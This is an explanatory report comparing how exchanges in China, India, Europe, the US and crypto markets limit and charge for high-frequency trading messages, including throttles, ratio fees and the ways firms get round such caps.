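Regulators have also targeted speed more directly. The law firm JunHe reports that in 2026 the exchanges made brokers stop giving individual clients their own connections and move clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centers. Losing a server next to the exchange's computers probably hurts a trader more than having to file a test report.

### Foreign investors

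Foreign firms feared they would pay higher fees than Chinese ones. In July 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges assured them that the same fee standards would apply to everyone, according to Caixin Global's *Stock Exchanges Pledge Equal Treatment for Chinese, Foreign High-Frequency Traders* (2024).

Many foreign investors buy mainland shares through Stock Connect, a link between the Hong Kong and mainland exchanges. Since January 12, 2026, they have had to report their program trading to their Hong Kong brokers, who pass the reports on through the Hong Kong exchange. The high-frequency thresholds are the same as for domestic investors. Those who split orders can claim the same exemption from the extra reports, but most of them must send supporting documents, according to HKEX's *Latest Arrangements for Northbound Program Trading Reporting* (2025).

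Swaps are treated more leniently. In a swap, a broker pays an investor the return on a share that the investor doesn't own, and the broker often buys the share itself to cover that payment. Yang (2026) writes in *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* that foreign investors who trade this way don't currently have to disclose all the underlying transactions or meet every abnormal-trading standard across their swaps and ordinary trades combined. A firm that uses both can therefore look less active than it is.

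### Futures exchanges attach a price

China's futures exchanges have gone further than the stock exchanges in making it expensive to be classed as high-frequency, mostly by withholding discounts. According to *China programme trading rules to boost futures market*, an article on Risk.net, they stopped paying commission rebates to such firms. The China Financial Futures Exchange halved several fees for 2026, but its *Notice On Reducing The 2026 Delivery Fee* (2025) excludes high-frequency traders from the reduction. Srinivasan (2025) reported in *Chinese exchanges exempt fees for traders from next year* that other large derivatives exchanges made the same exception when they waived fees from 2026.

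According to the Risk.net article's prediction, futures firms could adjust their strategies to avoid the classification under the new rules. The article gives no figures on how many firms have done so or what they changed. The prediction is easy to believe, though, because a rebate can determine whether a strategy with a tiny profit per trade makes money.

A firm can stay just under a threshold only if it knows what the threshold is. According to Yang, the futures exchanges have given only verbal guidance on their high-frequency standard. They also gave verbally their definition of program trading, the broader category that triggers basic reporting. In mid-2025, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Evolvement of programme trading regulation in China*, reported that definition as five or more orders in one second, at least five times in a day. By May 2026, Yang gave it as ten orders in one second, ten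 times in a day. Because the definition counts repeated bursts, a single unusual second won't bring an account under it, as it would under the stock exchanges' rule.

Since June 1, 2026, CFFEX has also charged a fee to clients who trade monthly stock index options if both their daily message count and their order-to-trade ratio exceed set levels, according to its *Notice On Collecting Tiered Order Submission Fees On Equity Index Options* (2026). A client with a high message count but a low order-to-trade ratio pays nothing, unlike an account that passes Shanghai's thresholds. Market makers are exempt in the contracts they are obliged to quote, and CFFEX combines accounts under the same control.

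On October 12, 2026, four other futures exchanges proposed a list of program-trading violations, which includes breaches of the high-frequency rules by members that aren't futures brokers. The proposed punishments range from a warning to a ban from the market, according to JRJ's *On Program Trading! Four Futures Exchanges' Latest Announcement* (2026).

### How many accounts left the class

The CSRC counted just over 1,600 high-frequency accounts at the end of June 2024, more than 20% fewer than a year earlier, which implies at least 2,000 in mid-2023. Instances of behavior that triggered the abnormal-trading monitors had fallen by nearly 60% in three months.

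Both figures come from a year before the 2025 rules took effect, so those rules could have caused the fall only if traders anticipated them. The CSRC also said that program trading as a whole declined that year. Some of the missing accounts may have slowed down to get below the threshold, while others may have closed or had less trading to do. In a June 2026 speech, CSRC chairman Wu Qing listed steering traders toward lower frequency and speed among the regulator's measures, but National Business Daily's *CSRC Chairman Wu Qing: Continue to Improve the Regulation of Program Trading* (2026) gives no newer count.

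### The account that would send 310

Under a fixed count, a single message can bring all the consequences of being classed as a high-frequency trader at once. An account that would send 310 messages in its busiest second, but stays well under 20,000 for the day, can avoid the label by briefly delaying 11 of them to stay at 299.

The delay might leave an outdated offer open to trade. If each of the 11 messages would have withdrawn an offer of 1,000 shares, and the price moves 0.01 yuan against each offer before the account can withdraw it, the account loses 10 yuan per offer, or 110 yuan (about $15) in total. The real cost is probably lower, because most delayed messages would do no harm and the account can choose to delay the least urgent ones. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile if the label carried almost any cost.

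An account that would send 3,000 messages in that second faces a different choice. It would have to hold back 2,701 of them, which takes another nine seconds to clear at 299 a second. At 10 yuan each, the delays would cost about 27,000 yuan. More generally, an account that wants to send N messages will stay under the line if:

(N − 299) × cost of delaying one message < cost of being in the class

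If high-frequency status cost an account 5,000 yuan for each day it crossed the line, accounts that wanted to send between 300 and 798 messages would all stop at 299. Accounts that wanted to send more would accept the label, and the threshold would then give them no reason to slow down, since an account that cut its burst from 3,000 messages to 1,000 would still be high-frequency. The rule therefore has the most influence over accounts just above the line, which put the least strain on the exchange, and little over the heaviest senders.

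With a fee on each message above 299, by contrast, the first account would pay for 11 messages and the second for 2,701, so either would save money by sending one fewer. If the stock exchanges set traffic fees, their effect will depend on whether the fees rise with each extra message or are the same for everyone in the class.

The Shanghai exchange kept the discretion to class an account as high-frequency in "other circumstances", which might include an account that stops at 299 every day. It also has a standard for abnormal bursts of orders, and can treat a trader who repeatedly comes close to it as having crossed it. The exchanges gave brokers the figures for this standard but didn't publish them, according to Yang and Tang. Vagueness discourages traders from stopping one message short of a limit, but it also makes it harder for honest traders to know whether they have complied.

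The count also depends on how the exchange defines a second. If it uses clock seconds, a burst of 310 messages split evenly across two of them counts as 155 in each. The rules don't specify whether it uses clock seconds, or how long an account stays in the class after one second that meets the threshold. A trader could also split the burst between two accounts, since the Shanghai thresholds apply to each account separately.

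### India's line for small investors

SEBI's February 2025 rules on algorithms for retail investors use a much lower threshold, which the exchanges set at 10 orders per second. Investors who write their own programs must register them with the exchange, through a broker, only if they want to exceed that rate. This threshold is milder than China's because registration is mostly paperwork, and investors who have registered have no further reason to stay below it. It is separate from India's ratio charge.

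### Taxes on fast cancellations

France began taxing fast cancellations in 2012. According to the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, the tax applies to traders who use programs to choose and send their orders, and who send, change or cancel them within half a second. If changed and cancelled orders exceed 80% of all the orders they send in a day, they owe 0.01% of the value of the excess.

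Suppose a firm sends 10,000 orders of €5,000 each, cancels 9,500 of them within half a second and trades the other 500. The first 8,000 cancellations are free. The other 1,500 are worth €7.5 million, so the firm owes €750, or €1.50 per trade. Borsa Italiana's ratio charge would cost it nothing, because the firm sends 20 orders per trade and the allowance is 100.

Italy added a similar tax in 2013, at 0.02% on changes and cancellations above 60%. The same firm would owe €3,500 a day, or €7 per trade. In Friederich and Payne's Milan sample, a market maker earned at most about €3.25 on a trade of that size, so a firm paying this tax could not have made markets in the usual way.

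Both countries therefore exempted market making. The French tax also covered only firms that operated in France, so a trading firm based entirely in London could cancel orders in Paris without paying it. The market-making exemptions protect liquidity, but they leave few firms to tax because market makers send most of the messages.

The taxes apply only to the excess, so a firm that goes slightly over the 60% or 80% line owes very little. The time limit is a sharp cutoff, since cancelling an order after 0.51 seconds instead of 0.49 keeps it out of the count. A firm that doesn't urgently need to withdraw its orders can easily avoid the tax by waiting. Italy's version began on the same dates as its much broader tax on completed trades, so Capelle-Blancard's comparison with Germany can't separate the effects of the two.

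## Hard limits on messages per second, and how they compare with fees

Most of the schemes described so far let every message into the exchange and deal with the sender afterwards, through a bill, a report or a fine. Under a gateway throttle, once a firm has sent its permitted number of messages, the gateway where its connection enters the exchange rejects any more until some time has passed. Exchanges in Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong all use throttles, and those in Chicago and Frankfurt also charge for heavy traffic.

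### How a throttle counts

The limit usually applies to a session, which is one logged-in connection between a trading firm and the exchange. CME Group, which runs the big Chicago derivatives exchanges, says several traders and strategies can share a session. They then share its message allowance, so a program that floods the session can stop another trader's program from sending anything.

The simplest method is to count the messages sent within each clock second. Hong Kong's exchange sells capacity in units of two messages per second, and HKEX's *Orion Central Gateway (OCG)* gives the example of a broker with four units that sends 12 messages between 10:23:36 and 10:23:37. The gateway accepts the first eight and rejects the other four. The count resets each second, so the broker could send 16 messages within a few thousandths of a second, eight just before the reset and eight just after.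 If the broker's clock differs slightly from the gateway's, nine messages that the broker meant to spread over two seconds can arrive within one, and the gateway rejects the ninth.

Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, uses a sliding window, so there is no boundary between intervals for firms to exploit. When a message arrives, the gateway counts the messages it received in the preceding interval and rejects the new one if the count has already reached the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 per second and a firm has sent 50 messages in the past 0.4 seconds. The next one must wait 0.6 seconds, until the oldest of the 50 drops out of the window. Eurex counts messages when they arrive, and network delays can bunch together messages that were sent at proper intervals. The software described in OnixS's *Throttling*, a manual for firms that connect to Eurex, therefore stays three messages below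 the limit by default, sending at most 47 when the limit is 50.

CME counts a session's messages over a three-second window, which opens when it processes the first message, and resets the count when the window ends. CME Group's *Messaging Controls* gives a limit of 500 for new orders and changes. This seems to be a per-second rate averaged over the window, which would allow 1,500 messages per window, even if they all came in the first tenth of a second.

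A token bucket, which is common in internet services, gives the sender a store of credits that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each message uses one credit. With a maximum of 100 credits and a refill of 30 per second, a firm that hasn't sent messages recently can send 100 at once and 30 per second after that.

The three exchanges compare as follows:

| | Limit per session | Counting window | Excess messages | Cancellations |
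|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKEX | 2 per second for each unit bought | One clock second | Rejected; severe excess ends the session | In the same count |
| Eurex | 50, 150 or 250 per second | Sliding | Rejected; repeated rejections end the session | Apparently in the same count |
| CME | 500 for new orders and changes | Three seconds from the first message | Rejected above 500; session ends above 750 | Separate limits of 1,000 and 1,500 |

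Some systems queue the excess instead. The Reuters trading gateway described in Software AG's *Throttle* holds extra orders until the window has room, unless the firm's session is set to reject them. For a fast trader, a queue can be worse than a rejection, because a queued order may reach the market seconds later at an outdated price. After a rejection, the program can reassess whether to send the order.

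Exchanges disconnect firms that repeatedly exceed the limit. On Turquoise, a London trading venue, a connection could exceed its rate 20 times in 30 seconds before it was cut off, according to the venue's *Trading Technical Parameters* (2016). The American exchange group Cboe has a similar rule for the volume of data. Under its *Inbound Bandwidth Limit*, a disconnected firm must explain in writing what went wrong and what it has fixed before it can reconnect. If it is disconnected again the same day, it must also pass a test.

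CME has a separate allowance for cancellations, so a program that has sent too many new orders can still cancel them. If cancellations and new orders shared a limit, a firm that had used up its allowance couldn't withdraw offers that had become dangerous.

### Two hundred messages at fifty a second

Suppose a market maker quotes both sides of 100 stocks through a session limited to 50 messages per second. A jump in the index makes all its quotes out of date, and the firm needs 200 messages to replace them. Evenly spaced, they take four seconds. If the firm sends 50 at the start of each one-second window, the last batch leaves after three seconds.

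A well-written program would send the urgent changes first. When prices have risen, only the 100 selling offers can lose money, so the firm changes 50 of them at once and the other 50 a second later. If each of the delayed offers is for 300 shares and priced one cent too low, the firm can lose up to $150 to other traders during that second. Traders who specialize in outdated offers need far less than a second to act.

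Options market makers face this problem with a single company. Eurex's *Excessive System Usage Fee* (2025), a concept paper on the exchange's charge for heavy traffic, gives the example of a market maker who must quote calls and puts at seven exercise prices for each of six expiry dates. The values of all 84 contracts change when the underlying share moves.

Exchanges therefore let traders do more with one message. A mass quote, for example, carries new prices for many contracts. If each one held 50 prices, the market maker above would need four messages instead of 200. CME allows 400 mass quotes and quote cancellations per second on a session. Above that, it rejects the excess and tries to cancel every quote the session has posted. This protects the market maker from trading at old prices but leaves other traders with less to trade against.

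A mass cancellation withdraws many orders with one message. Eurex had a "Panic Cancel" function for deleting all of a firm's orders and quotes, according to a presentation by Deutsche Börse (2023). According to FX News Group's *HKEX to introduce "Kill Switch" on HK securities market*, Hong Kong's kill switch uses a dedicated session that costs HK$6,000 a month (about $770). Using it blocks the broker number from sending more orders that day unless the exchange accepts a written explanation. With mass cancellation, the market maker can pull all 200 offers at once, but it still needs up to four seconds to post new ones.

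Cancel on disconnect covers the case where a firm can't send messages. Under a separate safeguard against broken-up messages, CME logs out a session that has too many messages waiting. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* explains that CME then tries to cancel all resting orders for sessions registered for cancel on disconnect, and all quotes from mass-quote customers. Otherwise, the firm's old orders and quotes would stay in the market with nobody able to change them. CME also planned to let options firms link sessions in the second quarter of 2026, so that a protection triggered on one session would cancel the quotes on all linked sessions, according to FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality*.

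A firm can also buy more capacity. In Eurex's *Price List to Connection Agreement* (2026), a high-frequency session limited to 150 transactions per second costs €260 a month, or €520 from the seventh session on. Eurex refunds up to €1,040 of a firm's session fees each month, enough for four of these sessions, which together allow 600 messages per second. The market maker in the example could use two of them to update all 200 prices immediately. The session fees are small next to the price of a fast connection inside Eurex's data center, which starts at €6,000 a month. In Vienna, Wiener Börse (2026) charges €400 a month for 50 messages per second and €750 for 150.

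Hong Kong once charged far more. Mondo Visione's *HKEx scheme will enable stock exchange participants to increase throttle rate* reported a one-off charge of $100,000, presumably in Hong Kong dollars (about US$13,000), for each extra order per second. Since January 2015, under a rule announced by HKEX (2014), brokers have also been able to raise their limit temporarily, by the day or month. This suits firms that need extra capacity only when a large share sale or an index change is coming.

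A session throttle doesn't fix how much one firm can send, because the firm can buy more sessions at these prices. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics* gave a maximum of 80 sessions per participant on one gateway. Eighty of Eurex's largest sessions could together send 20,000 messages per second.

### What EU law requires

MiFID II requires exchanges in the EU to slow the flow of orders when their systems near capacity. A technical standard, RTS 7, also requires them to limit the number of orders per second that each member sends. A companion standard, RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to set similar limits on themselves, so a faulty program's orders should face two limits before they reach the market.

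RTS 6 requires two limits on activity, alongside checks on the price and size of orders. A maximum message limit restricts how many messages a firm sends. A repeated automated execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has run, and after a set number it disables the system until authorized staff turn it back on. This throttle can catch a program that repeats a mistake too slowly to exceed a per-second limit.

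A sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022 led ESMA and the national regulators to examine, in 2024, how well firms apply these checks. Most firms had them, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on February 26, 2026, sets out what national regulators should look for. It isn't binding, but the law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to read it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

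ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks and requires hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who may override it. The trading desk must not be able to bypass a hard block by switching it off, changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The firm's risk and compliance staff must be involved in any change to the limits.

ESMA leaves firms to set the values of their limits, which they should base on data, the type of trading, the securities and their volatility. Firms should record how often each control triggers and use those records to judge whether the limits work. They remain responsible when they use someone else's software, and must not rely only on the exchange's controls. They also have to test that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months.

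Some firms now use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading programs act on, often with no human in between. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. An advantage of message limits is that they work the same way however the program reached its decision.

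### What exchanges charge for heavy traffic

Throttles still allow a lot of wasteful traffic. One Eurex session limited to 250 messages per second could send 900,000 messages in an hour without breaking its limit. Exchanges discourage such traffic with fees based on daily totals. CME introduced such a fee for excessive cancellations in 2005, long before Milan and Toronto introduced their charges.

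The current version compares a firm's daily messages in a group of related products with the number of contracts it traded. Under CME Group's *Messaging Efficiency Program* (2025), changing an order during the main trading hours scores one point. Cancelling an order scores three, as does an order that was supposed to trade at once and didn't. New orders score nothing, and overnight all scores are a tenth as large. Cancelling an offer and entering a new one therefore scores three times as much as changing the price of the existing offer, which gives firms a reason to send one message instead of two.

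CME sets a benchmark ratio for each product group and reviews it every quarter. Firms that send up to 50,000 messages a day in the group are exempt. Firms that send 50,001 to 100,000 may reach three times the benchmark, those that send up to 150,000 may reach twice the benchmark, and those that send more must stay within the benchmark itself. A firm that exceeds its limit owes $1,000 per product group per day.

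Suppose the benchmark is 10 and a firm sends 60,000 new orders, 75,000 changes and 15,000 cancellations during the main hours, giving it a score of 120,000. If it trades 8,000 contracts, its ratio is 15, within the limit of 20 for a firm with 150,000 messages. One more message would lower the limit to 10, and the firm would owe $1,000. Further messages would not increase the charge. Milan's charge was similarly capped at €1,000 a day.

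CME forgives one surcharge per product group each month, and all of them if the firm's ratio for the whole month is within the benchmark. Neither waiver covers days when the ratio exceeded six times the limit. A session that sends over a million messages in a day, with a ratio above 500 in a product group, can incur a $10,000 surcharge and lose its connection until the firm explains the fault and how it will prevent a repeat. The threshold for a whole firm is 10 million messages. In January 2026 CME tightened this for futures on SOFR, a US short-term interest rate, to 5 million messages and a ratio of 50.

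Eurex has charged for excessive use since December 1, 2013, shortly after Germany passed its high-frequency trading law. Each firm has a daily limit in each product, which Eurex calculates as:

limit = volume traded × an allowance per contract + a fixed floor × a volatility factor

Market makers who quote enough get a higher floor, which rises further with narrower spreads. The volatility factor is one in calm markets and can go up to four.

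Eurex's concept paper works through a market maker that sends 1.5 million messages in a day. It traded 1,000 contracts, which adds 85,000 to the limit, and its floor is 495,000, so its limit is 580,000 and it is 920,000 messages over. The fee rises with the size of the excess:

| Excess messages | Fee per message | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| First 290,000 (up to 50% over the limit) | €0.05 | €14,500 |
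| Next 290,000 (50% to 100% over) | €0.10 | €29,000 |
| Remaining 340,000 | €0.25 | €85,000 |
| Total | | €128,500 |

A firm will notice a fee of €0.25 a message. On a day with the maximum volatility factor, though, the limit would be 85,000 + 4 × 495,000, or 2,065,000, and the firm would owe nothing. The factor, which Eurex added in December 2023, addresses one of the main objections to message fees, that they cost most during a panic.

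Eurex also makes allowance for accidents, charging nothing if a firm exceeds its limits in a product on three days or fewer in a month. On the fourth day the firm owes the fees for all four, so four days like the one in the example would cost €514,000. Firms can check where they stand against the limits in reports that Eurex issues about every 30 minutes, whereas Canadian firms learned the price of a message only after the month had ended.

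Eurex has since changed the formula to further encourage what it calls passive activity (Eurex, 2025). From December 15, 2025, each contract traded in share-index and bond futures earns 100 extra messages for the firm whose offer was already in the book and 25 for the firm that accepted it. A separate limit covers messages that don't change anything other traders can see, mostly orders that were meant to trade at once and failed. Eurex reported a "massive decrease" in these messages after it introduced the limit for futures, and it extended the limit to options. This is the exchange's own account, without a comparison group, but firms could plausibly drop failed orders more easily than quote updates.

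### A limit or a price

A throttle limits how fast a firm sends messages, while a daily fee discourages sending too many in a day. Eurex's floor for a firm that doesn't make markets in index futures is 375,000 messages a day. A session sending 250 messages per second would use that up in 25 minutes without exceeding the throttle. A burst of 1,000 messages in a hundredth of a second would exceed the throttle but use less than 0.3% of the daily floor. Milan's and Oslo's charges on order-to-trade ratios don't measure such bursts at all.

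The economist Martin Weitzman set out the general choice between prices and limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew exactly what an activity was worth to those who do it could get the same result with either. Regulators don't know this. With a limit, they know how much activity there will be but not what it will cost people to comply, while with a price they know the most anyone will pay to avoid one more unit but not the amount of activity.

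Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on two slopes. Applied to messages, one is how fast the harm from an extra message rises as traffic grows, and the other is how fast the value of an extra message to traders falls. In his simplest case, with straight lines and uncertainty only about what messages are worth to traders:

advantage of a fee over a limit = σ² × (slope of value − slope of harm) / (2 × slope of value²)

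Here σ² is the variance in what messages are worth, and both slopes are taken as positive. The fee is better if value falls faster than harm rises, and the limit is better if harm rises faster. The ratio of the expected loss from a fee to the expected loss from a limit is the square of the ratio of harm's slope to value's slope. If harm rises three times as steeply as value falls, the expected loss from the fee is nine times that from the limit.

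Whether a hard limit or a fee suits an exchange depends on the time scale. Suppose its computers can process 100,000 messages per second. A few thousand more messages delay nobody when the load is 40,000, but at 99,000 they start a queue that slows everyone. Because the harm rises so steeply near capacity, a hard limit makes sense. Over a whole day, each extra million messages costs about the same to store and check as the million before, which is a case for a fee. CME and Eurex use both in roughly this way.

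The argument for a limit is stronger in a panic. Updates are most valuable to traders when the system is busiest, so a fee set for ordinary days would hardly slow them down. But session throttles give exchanges slightly less certainty than Weitzman's limit does, because they restrict each connection, and the total number of messages depends on how many connections firms have bought. An exchange that sells extra throttle capacity combines a limit with a fee, since firms can pay to raise their limit per second.

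A limit can also block urgent messages while letting trivial ones through. The gateway treats an urgent cancellation and a pointless change alike unless the exchange gives them separate allowances, whereas a fee lets the firm decide which messages are worth paying for. CME's throttle treats message types differently, but it doesn't distinguish an urgent price change from a trivial one.

Throttles and fees also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Suppose a faulty program sends Eurex 10,000 messages per second for ten minutes. With a throttle of 250 messages per second, the gateway rejects nearly all of them and soon disconnects the session. The firm loses its access and possibly some money on old offers, and other traders notice little. Without a throttle, six million messages reach the exchange's matching computers and everyone else waits behind them. If the firm wasn't a market maker,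 had traded nothing and was trading index futures on a calm day, the Eurex formula would set a fee of about €1.34 million, or zero if this was one of the firm's first three breaches that month. Waiving the fee for accidents is reasonable only because the throttle has already limited the damage.

Throttles and fees cause different problems when an exchange sets them at the wrong level. A throttle that is too tight leaves market makers with outdated offers, and their customers pay through wider spreads. A fee that is too low lets too much traffic through, and one that is too high makes firms update less often. Dealers have long complained that exchanges make them pay for inadequate computers. When Eurex fined dealers whose automated quotes threatened to overload its system, some answered that the exchange could easily upgrade, according to WatersTechnology's *Eurex Blames Dealers for System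 Limits*.

*Liquid Speed* (Brolley and Zoican, 2023) proposes a fee that works on the same time scale as a throttle. An exchange would charge for messages sent during very short bursts of activity, when fast traders race to react to the same news. Exchanges usually sell speed through flat monthly connection fees, so a firm that has paid can join another race at no extra charge.

Suppose a market maker has left an outdated offer that is worth $3 to whoever accepts it first. Ten equally fast traders would each have a one-in-ten chance, worth 30 cents, so all of them would try. If each message in that burst cost $1, at most three would find it worth trying, because a fourth would have an expected gain of only 75 cents. The market maker would then have a better chance of cancelling in time. But it would also have to pay for its cancellations, and it might need 100 of them after a move in the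 index, so its benefit would depend on how much less often it lost these races. A throttle couldn't produce this result, because each of the ten traders sends only one message, far below its limit.

### Limits that grow with trading

Cryptocurrency exchanges have combined the two approaches by basing the number of requests a customer may send on how much the customer trades. Requests are usually instructions to place, change or cancel an order. According to the trading blog hftadvisory, some exchanges count requests over a time window while others measure a rate per second, and one exchange may count an order change against the customer's account while another counts it against the network address it came from.

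Deribit, an options exchange, used a token bucket in 2025 and grouped customers by their trading volume over the previous seven days. Those who had traded more than $25 million could send 100 requests at once and 30 per second after that. Those below $1 million could send 20 at once and then five per second. The market maker with 200 prices to change would need about 3.3 seconds in the top group and 36 seconds in the bottom one. A small firm therefore can't realistically quote 100 contracts, which makes it hard to grow into a large one. OKX, a larger exchange, offered its biggest customers higher limits if they traded a lot relative to the number of new orders and changes they sent.

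Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, tied requests to trading most directly. Under its 2025 rules, an account started with 10,000 requests and gained one more for every dollar it had ever traded. A customer whose orders were worth $100 could send about 100 requests per completed trade, the same as Milan's free allowance in 2012. With $1,000 orders, the allowance was about 1,000 requests per trade, so the rule was stricter for traders who placed small orders.

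The market maker in the earlier example reprices 50 times between trades and so sends 102 requests per trade. If its average trade is $50, each trade earns it only 50 requests, and the initial allowance of 10,000 covers the shortfall for about 190 trades. After that the account can send one request every ten seconds, which is too slow for making a market. Like CME, Hyperliquid lets a firm that has run out of new orders keep cancelling its old ones. Hyperliquid's separate limit for cancellations is twice the ordinary limit or 100,000 above it, whichever is lower.

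The allowance does little to restrain established firms. An account that has traded $1 billion has earned a billion requests, and the allowance would let it use them all in one busy hour. A lifetime allowance can't protect computers from such a burst, so Hyperliquid also limited the traffic from each network address per minute.

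## How trading firms can get round a cap

Hyperliquid's customers earn one request for every dollar they trade, so a customer who needs more requests can get them by trading more. Firms can get round any rule based on the order-to-trade ratio in the same way. A firm over its limit can make more trades instead of sending fewer orders, or it can arrange for some of its orders not to count.

Researchers have seen traders in India get round the charge in two ways, by moving orders into a price band that it exempted and by moving some business to a market with no charge. The wording of the rules would also allow the other methods below, but the published studies don't show whether firms used them.

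### Trades made only to raise the count

In Milan in 2012, a firm that placed 200,000 orders and made 1,000 trades in a day owed €1,000 for exceeding its allowance of 100 orders per trade. It could have avoided the fee by making about 1,010 more trades, which would have raised its allowance enough to cover all its orders, including those needed for the extra trades. This would have saved money if each extra trade cost less than about €1.

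The firm can buy at the best selling price and later sell at the best buying price, which costs it half the spread each time. The average spread was 13 basis points, so an average trade of €5,800 would cost about €3.80, which is far too much. But Milan's rule did not depend on the size of trades, so the firm could make small ones. A €100 trade would cost 6.5 cents, and 1,000 of them would cost €65, plus whatever the exchange and the clearing house charged per trade.

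Padding was less attractive to the heaviest senders, because the bill stopped at €1,000 however many orders they sent:

| Orders sent, with 1,000 trades | Extra trades needed | Most that each can cost | Trade size at which half the spread costs that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,000 | €1.00 | €1,540 |
| 600,000 | 5,000 | €0.20 | €310 |
| 1,947,000 | 18,470 | €0.05 | €83 |

In the bottom row, even a small fixed fee on each trade would use up the saving. Canada's regulator alone charged about 5.5 Canadian cents, or four euro cents.

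Padding the ratio with tiny trades looks even cheaper under the fee that Nasdaq introduced in July 2012. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012), Nasdaq charged firms with more than 100 orders for each order that traded "in whole or in part". The rate was half a cent per excess order up to a ratio of 1,000, according to PRIA's *Nasdaq Rolls Out New Trading Fees and Incentive Credits*, which also reports that the fee was later abolished. Each extra executed order therefore saved a firm over the limit 50 cents, while buying a single share with a one-cent spread costs half a cent, plus fees.

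Friederich and Payne found no sign of padding in Milan. Padding would raise the number of trades, which instead fell by about 10% relative to the comparison stocks. But their 51 stocks together had roughly 200,000 trades a day, so 1,000 extra trades by one firm would have added only 0.5%, too little to notice.

### Making padding expensive

Oslo's minimum of NOK 500 for an executed order makes padding (trading just to earn more free messages) more expensive but doesn't quite rule it out. Each extra executed order gave a trader 70 more free messages, worth NOK 3.50. At the average spread of 2.84% in the spring of 2012, half the spread on a NOK 500 trade was about NOK 7, so padding would have lost money. In the most valuable quarter of companies, the spread was 0.69% and the same trade cost about NOK 1.70, so a trader could still have gained if other fees were low. A minimum of NOK 2,000 would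 have made padding unprofitable there too.

Oslo also counted an order that traded in several pieces as one executed order. Milan counted each trade, so a firm whose 1,000-share offer went to ten buyers had ten trades to set against one order, even if it wasn't trying to inflate its trade count. The SEC's *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* gives this as a reason to compare share volumes instead of counting orders and trades.

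The European Commission's RTS 9 also requires a second ratio, by volume, which is harder to lower with tiny trades. Suppose each of the 200,000 orders is for 300 shares and each of the 1,000 trades is for 100. Counting every order once, the ratio by number is 199 and the ratio by volume is 599. If the firm adds 1,000 trades of one share each, the ratio by number halves to about 99.5, but the ratio by volume only falls to 593. To halve the ratio by volume, the firm would have to trade another 100,000 shares and pay the spread on all of them. The second ratio constrains the firm only if its limit is low enough, and many limits are very high.

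A firm can pad its trade count most cheaply by trading with itself, because it pays the spread to itself. Market manipulation law generally forbids such trades, called wash sales. They would have been technically easy in Oslo. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the exchange had since 2010 let members choose to have their own orders trade with each other before anyone else's at the same price. A ban is also hard to police, because programs make wash sales by mistake. A legal article, *Market manipulation and algorithmic trading*, warns of this risk and advises traders to build in checks. An exchange can avoid having to judge intent by not counting trades with the same owner on both sides.

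### Splitting a firm up, or pooling it

A firm can't get round a pure ratio cap by dividing its activity between accounts. If the Milan firm had split itself into two members, each with 100,000 orders and 500 trades, each would have been 50,000 orders over its allowance. Together they would have been 100,000 over, the same as the single firm.

Pooling works much better. Suppose the firm pools its business with a broker that sends 30,000 orders for its clients and makes 3,000 trades. Together they have 230,000 orders and 4,000 trades, a ratio of 57.5, and owe nothing. Milan counted a member's own orders and its clients' orders together, so a fast trader that reached the exchange through a large broker could have used the other clients' trades to lower its ratio. RTS 9 reduces the scope for pooling by calculating a separate ratio for each security, and Vienna sets separate limits for a member's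 own orders and its clients' orders.

Splitting messages across accounts does help against a fixed limit, such as Shanghai's 20,000 messages a day per account. The Government Office for Science study reports that Nasdaq applied its fee only to firms that sent more than a million orders a day. Nasdaq calculated the order-to-trade ratio separately for each identifier, the code that a firm trades under. If it also applied the million-order threshold to each identifier, a firm sending 1.8 million orders could have avoided the fee by sending 900,000 under each of two identifiers.

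To stop a firm from getting round a cap by using several accounts, an exchange can count all accounts under one owner together, as China's financial futures exchange does with its charge on index options. The exchange must then know who controls each account, which is harder when investors trade through brokers in another country. Gateway throttles don't have this problem, because exchanges openly sell extra sessions and expect firms to buy them.

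### Orders that don't count

Every exemption gives firms a reason to adjust their orders to qualify for it. In India in 2012, traders moved futures orders to within 1% of the last price, where they were exempt, and the overall order-to-trade ratio didn't fall measurably.

Whether that counts as evasion depends on what the regulator wanted. SEBI hoped to protect offers near the market price, and the traders' behaviour fit that aim. But Aggarwal and colleagues quote SEBI's 2012 circular, which also told exchanges to stop any "order flooding" by algorithms. An order 0.9% from the last price puts the same load on an exchange's computers as one 1.1% away.

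Nasdaq's rule was less abrupt than a single cutoff. It weighted each order by its distance from the best price in the country, so a firm could lower its ratio by pricing orders closer to the market. With a single cutoff, an order just inside it doesn't count and one just outside counts in full, so firms will cluster just inside.

Whether an order counts towards a cap can depend as much on its type as on its price. Jørgensen and colleagues expected Oslo's fee to affect traders who exploit price gaps between exchanges, because their orders neither last a second nor improve a price. However, Oslo Børs also exempted "fill or kill" orders, which trade in full at once or expire. A trader could therefore keep an order out of the count by marking it fill-or-kill instead of sending an ordinary order and cancelling it a millisecond later, although this makes little difference to the rest of the market.

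RTS 9 counts a failed fill-or-kill order as two orders, which stops firms from using that type to get round a cap, but it favors other types. Under the FCA's *Counting methodology for orders set out for each type*, an iceberg order, which is a large order that displays a small part of its quantity at a time, counts once. An iceberg order for 10,000 shares that shows 500 at a time counts as one order, while posting the same shares in separate orders of 500 counts as 20.

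### Another exchange or another product

Friederich and Payne point out that rival venues seemed to offer firms "a simple way around" Milan's charge, yet little trading moved to them. They suggest this was partly because some investors' technology or mandates restrict them to the main exchange. A market maker that moves its quotes to a rival venue can't trade with those investors there.

After the 2009 charge on futures in India, some orders moved to the underlying stocks. SEBI later closed this route by extending its rules to them.

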